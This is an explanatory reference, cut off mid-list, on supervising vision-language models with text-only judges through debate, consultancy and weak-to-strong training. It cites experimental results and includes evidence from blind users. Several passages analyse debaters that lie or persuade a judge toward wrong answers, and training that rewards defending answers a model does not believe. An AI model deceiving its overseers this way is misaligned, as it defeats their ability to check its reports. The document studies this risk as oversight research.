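# Supervising AI systems that see or hear when the supervisor can only read text

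## What is the problem of supervising a system whose input you cannot perceive?

Vision-language models take images and text as input and write text. Developers improve them partly by having a judge, either a person or another model, read their answers and decide which ones to reward. The judge can usually look at the same image, but sometimes has to decide from text alone.

For example, a street photograph might show a roadside sign that its painter misspelled as MMOTEL. Two vision-language models receive the photograph and a question about what is written on the sign. One answers MOTEL and the other answers MMOTEL. A language model that never receives the photograph must choose which of them to reward. Its language prior, meaning what it would guess from general knowledge and the wording of the question, favours the wrong answer, MOTEL.

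Real models do misread signs like MMOTEL. *When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) asked 15 models to transcribe a misspelled word in each of 781 generated scenes, where the setting suggested the usual spelling. (The MMOTEL sign comes from an earlier benchmark that the paper cites.) Every model sometimes returned the usual word instead of the printed one, at rates from 8.45% to 58.51% on clear images. When everything except the target text was greyed out, the rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 29.58% to 11.01%, so the surrounding scene evidently influenced the reading. The images were chosen to provoke this error, so the rates are a poor guide to how models read ordinary signs. But they do imply that models often disagree on unusual ones. The most accurate model transcribed 90% of the words as printed and the least accurate 32%, so the two gave different answers on at least 57% of the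 images.

### Scalable oversight and its protocols

The wider research problem of how a weaker supervisor can reliably supervise a more capable system is called scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) expect that any solution will involve "extracting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models". Proposed methods differ in how the systems interact and, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, in what information each system can access. These methods have so far been used mostly in research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production.

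Debate is the best known of these methods. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In a debate about the sign, the model that answered MMOTEL might point to a doubled first letter, and its opponent would have to explain the letter away or deny that it is there.

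In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it, and the judge then accepts or rejects that answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) have the consultant argue for the correct answer half the time and an incorrect one otherwise. They intend this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the humans cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

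Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, come closest to the street sign. Their debaters are vision-language models and their judge is a language model without access to the image. They assign no positions: each model defends the answer it gave on its own. Debates therefore take place only on the disagreement set, the questions on which two sighted models answer differently. (A sighted model is simply the supervised model, the one with access to the image.)

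Debate and consultancy produce verdicts, and weak-to-strong supervision is one way for a developer to use those verdicts to improve a model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) take a strong model already trained on large amounts of data and train it further on a weaker model's labels. The strong model might learn to copy the weaker model's mistakes, but the researchers hope it already represents the task well enough for imperfect labels to bring out its existing abilities. In the sign example, the text-only judge's choice between MOTEL and MMOTEL would become a training label for a model that can see the letters.

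### Three gaps between supervisor and system

Researchers tend to call the supervisor in all these experiments "weak", and the word covers three different handicaps.

A supervisor may reason less well than the system it supervises. Kenton and colleagues study this handicap with what they call closed tasks, including mathematics and logic questions, for which the judge and debaters read the same text. The judge has all the information it needs in that text or in its general knowledge. When it fails, it is because it cannot reason from that information to the answer, and a clear argument may help it do so.

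A supervisor may also lack a document that it could have read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ask questions about science-fiction stories of several thousand words. The debaters have the story and the judge does not, although the judge may be just as good a reader. The experimenter imposes this handicap and can remove it. Kenton and colleagues do so by giving the judge the article and letting it answer directly, which provides a ceiling for comparison.

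Finally, a supervisor may be unable to perceive the kind of input that contains the evidence. Giving a text-only judge the photograph would not help, because the judge cannot process images. The experimenter could only replace it with a judge that can.

The distinction matters for reading the experiments, because studies often use one handicap to stand in for another. Adhikari and Lapata chose a text-only judge to mimic a lack of expertise in visual tasks. But their judge has about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size), while their debaters have about 7 billion. The judge cannot see, but it may well reason better than either debater, which makes it a doubtful stand-in for a supervisor who is weaker in every way. Kenton and colleagues include questions about images, but their judge sees the images too, so those questions test debate about images without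 showing what a judge can do when it cannot see them.

### Why a description is testimony

One could argue that a photograph is just another kind of document, so supervising a system without being able to see its input is a special case of supervising it without having a document it has read. Whether this is right depends on what the supervisor can check.

Khan and colleagues give their debaters a quotation tool. When a debater puts a passage in quotation marks, the tool searches the story for that exact string of characters and marks the quotation as verified or unverified. Khan and colleagues tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. A debater can still quote a genuine line out of context, or leave out the line that would settle the matter. But the judge gets a piece of the evidence itself, in a form it can read and no debater can forge.

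When a sighted model writes "the first letter on the sign appears twice", the sentence is the model's own description, so the judge cannot verify it by searching the source for those words, as it could with a quotation. The judge receives testimony, whose value depends on how well the model perceived the scene and how candidly it reported what it saw. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge this difference from the story-based experiments. Instead of quotations, their judge receives a detailed description of the image from each debater and compares the debater's arguments with that description. However, the description and the arguments come from the same model, so a model that misread the sign can still be consistent about it. The judge's instructions also state that debaters may only use premises they observe in the image, but a text-only judge cannot enforce this rule.

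Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that debate works only if the context that agents reveal "cannot be a lie". For example, two agents cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever uncovers it. Their own experiment with images met this condition because the agents revealed actual pixels to a judge built to classify pixels. A text-only judge in the sign case is much closer to the position of someone who never sees the coin, but it does have some clues, since descriptions can contradict each other or clash with known facts. How much a judge can learn from such clues is a separate question.

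A model's testimony can also be false without being dishonest. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which is reporting what is true. The model that answered MOTEL may not have noticed the extra letter at all. Cheng and colleagues note that their measure of rewriting does not imply that a model first recognised the printed text and then corrected it. If the error occurs in perception, a protocol that made the model completely honest would still give the judge the wrong word.

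### Where the gap arises in practice

Vision-language models are widely available and could serve as judges, but some developers still choose a text-only judge for efficiency or speed. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a model to describe images and compute its reward with a text-only model of only 3 billion parameters, which they credit with making the training highly efficient. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *CaptionQA*, a benchmark that scores descriptions by having a text-only model answer questions from them. They chose a model slightly less accurate than GPT-5 because it was roughly a hundred times faster.

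People who are blind or have low vision face this gap because of a disability rather than a design choice. Many now use AI descriptions to read labels, choose clothes or follow what friends post online. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, give the example of a model that reads "6mg" on a medicine as "8mg". The wrong description sounds as fluent as a correct one. Users check descriptions by running the same picture through several tools, using touch or smell, and asking a sighted person when the stakes are high. Participants in the interviews for *More Than Just Access* (2026) found checking easiest when they already knew the subject, and one caught a mistaken measurement only because of this knowledge. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes the inability to confirm AI output independently as a fundamental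 problem for these users, and notes that some treat the systems as more authoritative than they are. A deaf person who depends on a machine's account of a recording faces the same problem with sound. These users can still often check more than a text-only model can, because they can pick up the medicine bottle or ask a neighbour.

There is also data that people could inspect but in practice never do. Irving and colleagues imagine a question about a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, too large for a person to view in full. A person could still examine any small region that a debater pointed to, so this case lies between lacking a document and lacking a sense. Yang and colleagues note that in robotics and in systems of cooperating AI agents, written descriptions increasingly serve as the record of what the cameras saw, and later planning relies on that record. A planner that receives only this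 text cannot check it against the images, just as the judge in the sign example cannot.

### Correctness, completeness and usefulness

To say whether supervision has improved a description, one first has to say what a good description is. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, offer two measures. Let B_x be the set of elementary facts about an image x, and B_y the set of elementary claims in a description y. The overlap B_x ∩ B_y contains the claims that are true of the image, and vertical bars denote the number of items in a set. Then:

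completeness = |B_x ∩ B_y| / |B_x|

correctness = |B_x ∩ B_y| / |B_y|

Completeness is the share of the image's facts that the description states, and correctness is the share of the description's claims that are true. A description is faithful if its correctness is high.

Suppose that eight facts about the street photograph matter, and that a model writes, "A sign stands beside the road. It reads MOTEL. There is a red car below it." The statements about the sign's position and the car are true and the one about its wording is false, so correctness is 2/3 and completeness is 2/8. If the model dropped the false statement, correctness would rise to 1 and completeness would stay at 2/8. If it instead added a bicycle that is not in the picture (a hallucination), correctness would fall to 2/4 and completeness would not change. A cautious model can therefore score perfectly on correctness while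 saying very little, and completeness alone does not penalize invented details.

Tang and colleagues concede that nobody can observe these sets directly. They approximate the facts of an image with a list of questions about it, and they break the description into separate claims for checking. A model can find out how many of the questions a description answers using only the description and an answer key, but it needs the image to check whether a claim is true. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) likewise attaches the image when it checks claims and withholds it when it measures how much a description conveys. A text-only judge can thus help estimate completeness if someone with access to the image supplies the right answers, but it has no comparable way to assess correctness.

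A third measure, usefulness, is how well a reader who has only the description performs a task, which in most studies means answering questions about the image. Yang and colleagues write it as A = LLM(Q, C), where a language model receives a question Q and a caption C and produces an answer A, which the experimenter compares with the key. The reader may also reply that the caption does not contain the answer, which scores higher than a wrong answer but lower than a right one. A false statement therefore lowers the score if a question depends on it. But a false description can still be more useful than a true one. Asked what kind of business the sign advertises, a reader who has the false report that it says MOTEL answers correctly, while a reader who has only the true report that it carries white capital letters cannot answer.

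Much depends on which questions the experimenter asks and who wrote the answer key. If the question is what is printed on the sign and the key has MMOTEL, the false report loses the point it won before. If the key has MOTEL, the faithful report loses the point instead, and a text-only reader cannot notice the error. Such keys do contain errors. Yang and colleagues, who used AI models to draft their questions, measured question accuracy of 86% to 88% before quality control and 95% to 100% after checks by models and people. Xing and colleagues had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, write the questions and answers that determine their reward. When Cheng and colleagues tested models on misspelled signs, those from the next generation of that family, Qwen3-VL, replaced the printed word with the expected one in 19% to 44% of cases.

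## What can a judge learn about an image from text alone?

A text-only judge can respond only to differences in the text it receives. If two photographs lead the sighted models to write the same words, the judge cannot tell them apart, however well it reasons.

Suppose a debate concerns one of two photographs. The sign reads MOTEL in photograph A and MMOTEL in photograph B. The photographs are otherwise identical, and each is equally likely to be the real one. Models do not always write the same thing about the same picture, so each photograph can produce many transcripts, some more probable than others. Let P(t) be the probability of transcript t when the models have photograph A, and Q(t) its probability when they have photograph B. The best possible judge picks, for each transcript, the photograph more likely to have produced it. Then:

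best accuracy = 1/2 + TV(P, Q)/2

TV(P, Q) = 1/2 × the sum over all transcripts t of |P(t) − Q(t)|

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. Here it is the largest amount by which the probability of any group of transcripts differs between the two photographs. It is 0 if both photographs produce each transcript with the same probability, and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

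The formula follows from the judge's strategy. Each transcript t adds 1/2 times the larger of P(t) and Q(t) to the judge's probability of being right. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Over all transcripts, the half-sums add up to 1 and the half-gaps add up to TV, so the judge is right with probability 1/2 × (1 + TV).

For example, suppose the transcript mentions a doubled letter 70% of the time when the sign reads MMOTEL and 40% of the time when it reads MOTEL, and that nothing else in it depends on the photograph. TV is then 0.3, and the best possible accuracy is 65%. A more intelligent judge could not exceed this, and a real judge would probably fall below it, because it would not know the two percentages. Studying the same transcript for longer would not raise the limit, but asking the models further questions might, since the answers could differ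 more between the photographs.

The limit is different when one photograph is more likely than the other. If 95% of signs have normal spelling, a judge that ignores the transcript and always answers MOTEL is right 95% of the time, but wrong about every misspelled sign. A text-only judge can therefore be highly accurate on a set of ordinary images while learning nothing about any of them.

### The imitation argument

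The following argument about how small the total variation distance can get is this reference's own. It concerns a debate with assigned sides, in which one debater always argues for MOTEL and the other for MMOTEL.

1. If the models have photograph A, the MOTEL debater is honest and the MMOTEL debater is lying. If they have photograph B, the roles are reversed.
2. Suppose a liar can describe the absent photograph exactly as an honest debater would describe it if it were present. The MMOTEL debater then opens with the same statements, with the same probabilities, whether it has photograph B or is making it up. The same holds for the MOTEL debater and photograph A.
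3. Each later statement is a reply to the text so far. If the text so far is equally probable under both photographs, and each debater replies to it in the same way under both, the next statement is equally probable too. This remains true for any number of rounds, and for any questions the judge asks.
4. P and Q are therefore identical, TV is 0, and the judge is right half the time.

Suppose one photograph shows a sign with one M and another shows the same sign with two. In a debate about either photograph, one debater can insist that the sign has only one M, and its opponent can insist with equal confidence that there are two. A different debater is honest in each case, but the text is the same, so a judge who reads only these claims can't tell which debater is honest.

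The second step requires a very capable liar, and how capable depends on the question. A debater can lie about the sign by describing the real scene accurately and changing one letter, but to lie about which of two companies grew faster according to a chart, it may have to invent a whole series of consistent values. Even imperfect imitation can leave the judge little better than chance. If it reduces TV to 0.1, the best possible judge is right only 55% of the time.

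### What gives a text-only judge leverage

The argument assumes that debaters are willing to lie, that they lie perfectly, and that the judge has no other information. In practice, debaters may argue only for what they believe. The judge may also notice contradictions in an invented description, use background knowledge, check some evidence itself, or consult independent witnesses.

An honest debater can check the photograph before each answer, while a liar has to keep its inventions consistent. Adhikari and Lapata tell their judge to look for inconsistencies. The judge scores every premise from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility, and must give a low acceptability score to any premise that conflicts with another from the same debater. It then discards any premise without top marks on all three. The instructions also treat detail as a sign of credibility, though a good liar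 can supply plenty of it.

Background knowledge helps when the false description is implausible. For example, a judge can reasonably doubt a report of an accordion in a kitchen. But this knowledge only changes how likely the judge considers each picture before reading the transcripts. It does not make the transcripts any more different, and it misleads the judge whenever the truth is unusual, as with MMOTEL.

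If debaters defend only answers they believe, none of them writes as if it had seen a different image, and the transcript depends on the photograph to the extent that their perception does. Suppose an honest model always reads MOTEL correctly but reads MMOTEL correctly only 70% of the time, and otherwise writes exactly what it would write about an ordinary sign. TV is then 0.7, so the best possible accuracy is 85%, and the remaining errors come from the model misreading the sign. Adhikari and Lapata, whose debaters work this way, acknowledge that an eloquent model with hallucinated descriptions can lead the judge to a false conclusion. Models also may not stay honest in training, because a developer who rewards them for winning debates gives them an incentive to defend answers they do not believe.

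Evidence that the judge can check itself avoids much of this difficulty, which is why revealed pixels and verified quotations matter so much in other debate experiments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, studied what happens when the judge can inspect the whole problem. They used programming tasks and puzzles about patterns in grids. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of it criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge heard only the proposer's defence. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and had almost no effect in the other two. (The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers.)

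In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge usually tested the critic's claims. On one task, the critic pointed out that a program accepted a tree that could not exist. The judge worked through a small case, confirmed the error and changed its verdict. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied that the code had a special rule for zero, which it did not. This judge did some checking of its own in 82% of its correct programming verdicts under consultancy, but only 31% under debate. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but the failures suggest that a judge can lose the benefit of checkable evidence by accepting or rejecting it without checking.

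A judge that can only read text can check some of the reasoning about an image. For example, if two models take the same values from a chart but reach different totals, the judge can redo the arithmetic. If the models disagree about the values themselves, arithmetic alone won't show which one read the chart correctly.

### When two models agree

A judge can get more evidence by consulting a second model, but the value of the two models' agreement depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two sighted models are each right on 80% of a set of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of the questions, and are right on 64/68 = 94.1% of those.

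Now suppose that on a random half of the questions, the models are either both right or both wrong. On these questions they always agree and are right 80% of the time. On the other half, their errors are still independent. Overall they agree on 84% of the questions and are both right on 72%, so an agreed answer is right 72/84 = 85.7% of the time. If they were both right or both wrong on every question, the second model would add nothing.

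| How often the models share one draw | They agree on | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 94.1% |
| Half the time | 84% | 85.7% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

So in this example, the more often the models agree, the less reliable their agreed answers are. A judge cannot tell from the agreement rate alone how reliable the agreed answers are. Two independent models that are each right about 91.2% of the time would also agree on 84% of the questions, and their agreed answers would be right about 99% of the time. To distinguish this case from the one in the table, the judge would need an answer key or information about why the models err.

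Even with independent errors, a second model of equal accuracy does not make the judge right more often overall. On the 32% of questions where the two models disagree, each is right half the time, so the judge can only guess. It is therefore right on 64% + 16% = 80% of all questions, the same as with one model (TV is 0.6 in both cases). But the judge does learn which answers deserve more trust and can withhold judgment on the rest. Adding a third independent model and taking a majority vote would raise the judge's accuracy to 89.6%.

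The assumption that models make independent errors is doubtful for misspelled signs, since every model that Cheng and colleagues tested sometimes gave the usual word instead of the misspelling. If two models made random spelling mistakes, they would rarely produce the same wrong word, so agreement would be excellent evidence that they had read the sign correctly. But if both change MMOTEL to the familiar spelling, they will agree on the wrong answer, MOTEL. The same problem arises when developers use agreement between descriptions as a training signal.

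### How blind people check AI descriptions

Several studies have examined how blind people decide whether to believe a machine's description of a picture. Participants use all the kinds of leverage described above, with mixed success.

Background knowledge can fail because people use it to explain an error away. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, observed six blind Twitter users as they read 14 tweets with mostly machine-written captions. Four captions were completely wrong. Although the researchers had warned participants that some captions would be wrong, they still tended to trust the captions and made up stories to reconcile them with the tweets. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the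 caption described a man doing a skateboard trick. One participant suggested that the man might be old. She had said that she trusted captions only 50% and normally checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, yet she thought she would probably have retweeted this one.

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people to see whether different wording would make readers more sceptical. Each participant read ten tweets whose captions stressed either the chance that the software was right or the chance that it was wrong. Four captions fitted their tweets badly, and all four were at least partly wrong. For these, average trust on a three-point scale was slightly lower when the wording stressed error (1.8) than when it stressed correctness (2.0). The wording made no difference for captions that fitted their tweets well, so it offers little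 protection against a plausible error. The software could also be very confident when it was wrong, as when it gave a 98% chance that a picture of an alligator showed a horse.

The software that produced these captions is about a decade old, but later users have faced similar difficulties. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the autumn of 2023, after asking each for examples of descriptions they had and had not trusted. Many tested apps in places they already knew. One tried an app in a familiar bar and dismissed the result because it listed brands that the bar did not sell. Background knowledge also led another participant to doubt a true description of a school staff room, because it included a vending machine, which they had never come across in a staff room before. A colleague confirmed that the machine was there.

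Some errors gave no cause for suspicion. One participant's app read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of October 1st, when the date was January 10th. The app gave its interpretation instead of the printed characters, so a listener could not notice the ambiguity.

Users can also ask a model follow-up questions to catch mistakes, but its answers may be less reliable than its first description. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) followed 20 experienced blind and low-vision users for two weeks. The initial descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 on average, but 22% of the answers to follow-up questions contained hallucinations. Participants still reported high trust. A model can also repeat a wrong answer when questioned. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed one person whose app called their white cane in a photo a hiking pole, and kept doing so when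 asked which of the two it was.

In a 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues directly tested the use of several descriptions of the same image. Fifteen blind and low-vision participants looked for unreliable claims about nine images, chosen because they were difficult or ambiguous. Participants received a single description for some images. For others, they received either a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or a merged version that showed where the descriptions agreed and disagreed and which details came from only one model. They had up to four minutes per image.

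| | One description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged (total) | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| False alarms (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants caught many more errors when they could compare descriptions. A smaller share of what they flagged was false alarms, so they had evidently not just become suspicious of everything. However, these counts do not show what share of the errors participants found, because nine descriptions usually contain more errors than one.

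Almost all the flags in the two comparison conditions (97 of 101 with the list, 112 of 118 with the merged version) came from inconsistencies between descriptions. Participants therefore had little protection against errors that all three models made. They also doubted some true details, such as a correct statement about Romania on a map, because only some models had mentioned them. One participant felt "pretty secure" about points that all the models agreed on, and said she would find the tool helpful for street signs. But if all nine descriptions of the MMOTEL sign said MOTEL, the tool would list the wrong word among the agreements.

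Disagreement between apps can also leave a user with no answer. One participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues photographed a room with two apps and could not tell whether an object was a clock or a hat. Some participants wanted apps to report their confidence, but one objected that an app has only its own measurements and cannot check its reading against the original document. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which proposes quality scores for models' explanations of images, warns that users might rely too much on the scores and leaves extensive testing with blind people to future work.

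A trusted sighted person is the closest equivalent to a debater who argues only for what they believe, and is less likely than another model to make the same mistakes as the app. Alharbi and colleagues found that participants also asked sighted people in passing when little was at stake. One participant checked the colour of a shirt with a driver on the way to university.

Blind people can often find their own evidence as well. Participants shook cans to identify the contents by sound, and one recognised corn on the cob by touch when an app suggested it was an ice pop. Another of Alharbi's participants asked an app for the extension number of their office phone, then dialled it to see whether the phone would ring, but reached the school counsellor. *Beyond Being Accurate* cites an experiment in which blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors after exploring images by touch in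 several layers.

For scientific figures, the evidence may already exist as text. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) advises researchers to compare descriptions from different models and consult colleagues, but describes this as a workaround rather than a full solution. In its worked example, each figure's description comes from the data and code behind the plot, which a researcher can inspect directly with a screen reader.

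## Does debate help a text-only judge choose the right answer?

In most early experiments debate helped the judge, but the judge could check some of the evidence for itself. Adhikari and Lapata gave their judge none of that evidence, and on average it was still right more often than any of the debaters. However, much of the gain may come from the judge's own reasoning, or from hearing a more reliable debater, rather than from anything the arguments revealed about the image.

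### Evidence that debaters cannot forge

Irving and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole digit. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, using no words and taking turns to reveal single pixels to a judge, 4 or 6 in total. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The agents could mislead the judge through their choice of pixels, but they could not change a pixel's value.

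| How the judge got its pixels | Accuracy with 4 pixels | Accuracy with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| From a debate in which the liar could change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| From a debate in which the liar named its digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The last row slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge only had to choose between two named digits instead of ten. Irving and colleagues partly offset this by trying all nine possible lies about each image and counting the image as a loss if any of them worked. In the middle row, the judge could choose any of the ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one. Debate still raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with 4 pixels and 15 with 6.

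Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. It was fairly easy, for example, to pass off a 5 as an 8. The rules let agents reveal only pixels that contained ink, but the best refutation of an 8 is a blank spot where its line should be. So a lie can succeed even when nobody can forge evidence, if the honest debater can't show the evidence that would refute it.

Random pixels are also an easy baseline to beat. A single agent choosing four pixels might have picked very informative ones, or ones that made a 4 look like a 9. Irving and colleagues did not compare debate with a single agent, so their result does not show how much of the benefit came from having an opponent.

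Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. Their judges could not read the story but could trust verified quotations from it. Each question had two possible answers.

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |

(The last human figure comes from readers in an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expect that it is too low for the questions they selected.)

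Consultants had the same quotation tool as debaters, but model judges who read only a consultant's arguments did barely better than judges with no help. Consultants defended the wrong answer half the time, and the judge could not know what an opponent would have quoted in reply. Verified evidence was therefore not enough without someone to present the other side's evidence.

Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This lowered the judge's accuracy in consultancy but raised it in debate, because debating models gained more from the added persuasiveness when they were defending the right answer. It would be useful to know whether the same holds when the judge has no quotations to rely on, since training models to win debates also trains them to persuade.

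### When the judge could see the image

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. Debate beat asking the judge directly in these tasks, but did not beat giving the judge the article. In the other tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate had little or no advantage over direct answering.

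One of those other tasks used MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge model that could process images, played both the judge and the debaters, so the judge could see the images and was as capable as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on this task, as it did on all the others, but Kenton and colleagues describe debate's results against direct answering as mixed across the tasks without a hidden article.

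They also warn that consultancy is a weak baseline for debate when the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. In a variant where the consultant chose its own answer, the judge accepted that answer equally often whether it was right or wrong. When a debater chose its answer and faced an opponent, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones slightly less often. This variant is the closest precedent for the experiment with a text-only judge, in which the models also defend their own answers.

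### A judge that has only testimony

In *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) used four open-source debaters with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a text-only Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, to reason step by step.

1. Two sighted models answered a question about an image separately. If they gave the same answer, there was no debate.
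2. Each model wrote a general description of the image.
3. In the first round, each model listed what it observed in the image that bore on the question, and argued from this to its answer.
4. In the second round, each read the transcript, picked out the points of disagreement and replied to them.
5. The judge read the question, both answers, the transcript and both descriptions. It listed every premise, scored each one and discarded those without top marks. It then checked whether the remaining premises fitted the same debater's description of the image, and chose an answer. On multiple-choice questions it could choose an answer that neither debater had defended.

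Consultancy used the same questions and number of rounds as debate, but the judge questioned only one model and had only that model's description. The consultant defended the answer it had given on its own.

Those questions came from three benchmarks. With four models there are six possible pairs, which gave about 8,700 debates in total.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Questions | Accuracy of the four models | Disagreements per pair |
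|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Yes/no, on perception and simple reasoning | 2,374 | 70.1% to 82.9% | 621 to 805 |
| MMMU | Multiple choice, college level | 847 | 38.4% to 46.8% | 460 to 535 |
| MathVista | Multiple choice, mathematics with images | 540 | 40.0% to 70.3% | 216 to 326 |

On the disagreement sets, the results were:

| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
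| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

The first column shows the model's own accuracy, and the other two show the judge's accuracy in the matches that the model took part in. Molmo-O was the weakest of the four models, and its opponents were often right when it was wrong. The judge could side with them, so the rise from 30.7% to 59.3% does not mean that Molmo-O itself improved.

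A more demanding test compares the judge with someone who picks an answer without reading the debate. Tossing a coin between the two debaters would give the right answer about 42% of the time, which is the average of the first column. The judge was right about 59% of the time, so it learned something from what it read or worked something out for itself. But a developer who knew that Qwen2.5-VL was the best of the four could accept its answer in every debate it entered and be right 55.0% of the time. The judge was right in 60.5% of those debates, a gain of 5.5 points. Qwen2.5-VL disagreed with its opponent on about 37% of all questions, so the gain across the full benchmarks is roughly 2 points.

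The advantage of debate over consultancy also shrinks as the model improves, from 12.8 points for Molmo-O to 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL. With about 4,200 debates, chance could easily produce a 0.6-point difference. Adding a second model to argue the other side seems to help a lot when the first model is poor, but very little when it is already the best available.

### Very unequal debaters

The judge lowered answer quality for some pairs of debaters. Adhikari and Lapata report that this happened when one debater was far more accurate than the other, as with Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME.

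The published counts help to explain why. MME questions have only two answers, so when two models disagree, exactly one is right. Molmo-O is right on 70.1% of the questions, Qwen2.5-VL is right on 82.9%, and they disagree on 670 of 2,374, or 28.2%. Both are therefore right on 62.4%, and Qwen2.5-VL alone is right on 82.9% − 62.4% = 20.5%. This means Qwen2.5-VL is right in 20.5/28.2 = 73% of the disagreements. To improve on Qwen2.5-VL, the judge would need to be right in more than 73% of them, without knowing which debater had the better record.

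Adhikari and Lapata deliberately did not tell the judge how accurate each model was. In practice, a developer would often know this from other tests. A judge that trusted the better model from the start might avoid some of these losses, but it would also be more likely to overrule the weaker model when that model was right.

### Did the more accurate models win?

Adhikari and Lapata also measured each model's win rate, the share of disagreements in which the judge picks that model's answer. They call a model "deceptive", a word that here does not imply intent, if it wins much more often than it is right.

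In debate, models' win rates rose with their accuracy and were close to it. The exception was LLaVA-OneVision, which won less often on the benchmarks where it was more accurate. In consultancy, there was no such relationship. Every model except Qwen2.5-VL won much more often than it was right, so the judge accepted many wrong answers when no other model argued against them.

Some of this contrast follows from the rules. When two models debate a yes/no question, the judge can only believe one of them, and only one is right. Their win rates therefore add up to 100%, and so do their accuracies, even if the judge picks winners at random. In consultancy, the judge evaluates the two models separately and can believe both, so both can have high win rates. The more accurate debaters won more often, which is informative because the rules do not guarantee it.

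Even a perfect match between win rate and accuracy is weak evidence that the judge's individual verdicts are correct. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its yes/no debates, and a judge picks it at random 60% of the time. The model's win rate then equals its accuracy, but the judge is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The accuracy table is therefore better evidence for debate than the win rates.

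### Better reasoning or better evidence?

The judge was a larger model than the debaters, and its training focused on reasoning. It could therefore have raised accuracy by solving problems the debaters got wrong, using only what they already agreed on about the images.

Some of the questions hardly need an image. One MMMU question that Adhikari and Lapata reproduce is how many molecules of the sweetener saccharin one can make from 30 carbon atoms, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen. A judge that can supply the formula of saccharin, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out that the correct answer is 4, because the carbon and the oxygen are each enough for only 4 molecules. It could then pick the debater who said 4, or choose 4 when neither debater did.

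This makes it important to know how well the judge would do alone. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both report how often their judges were right with no help. Adhikari and Lapata do not. Their baseline is the accuracy of the sighted models, and the judge receives image descriptions in both consultancy and debate. At least three further conditions would help to explain the result:

- The judge receives only the question and the possible answers. This would measure what it can do from its language prior and general knowledge.
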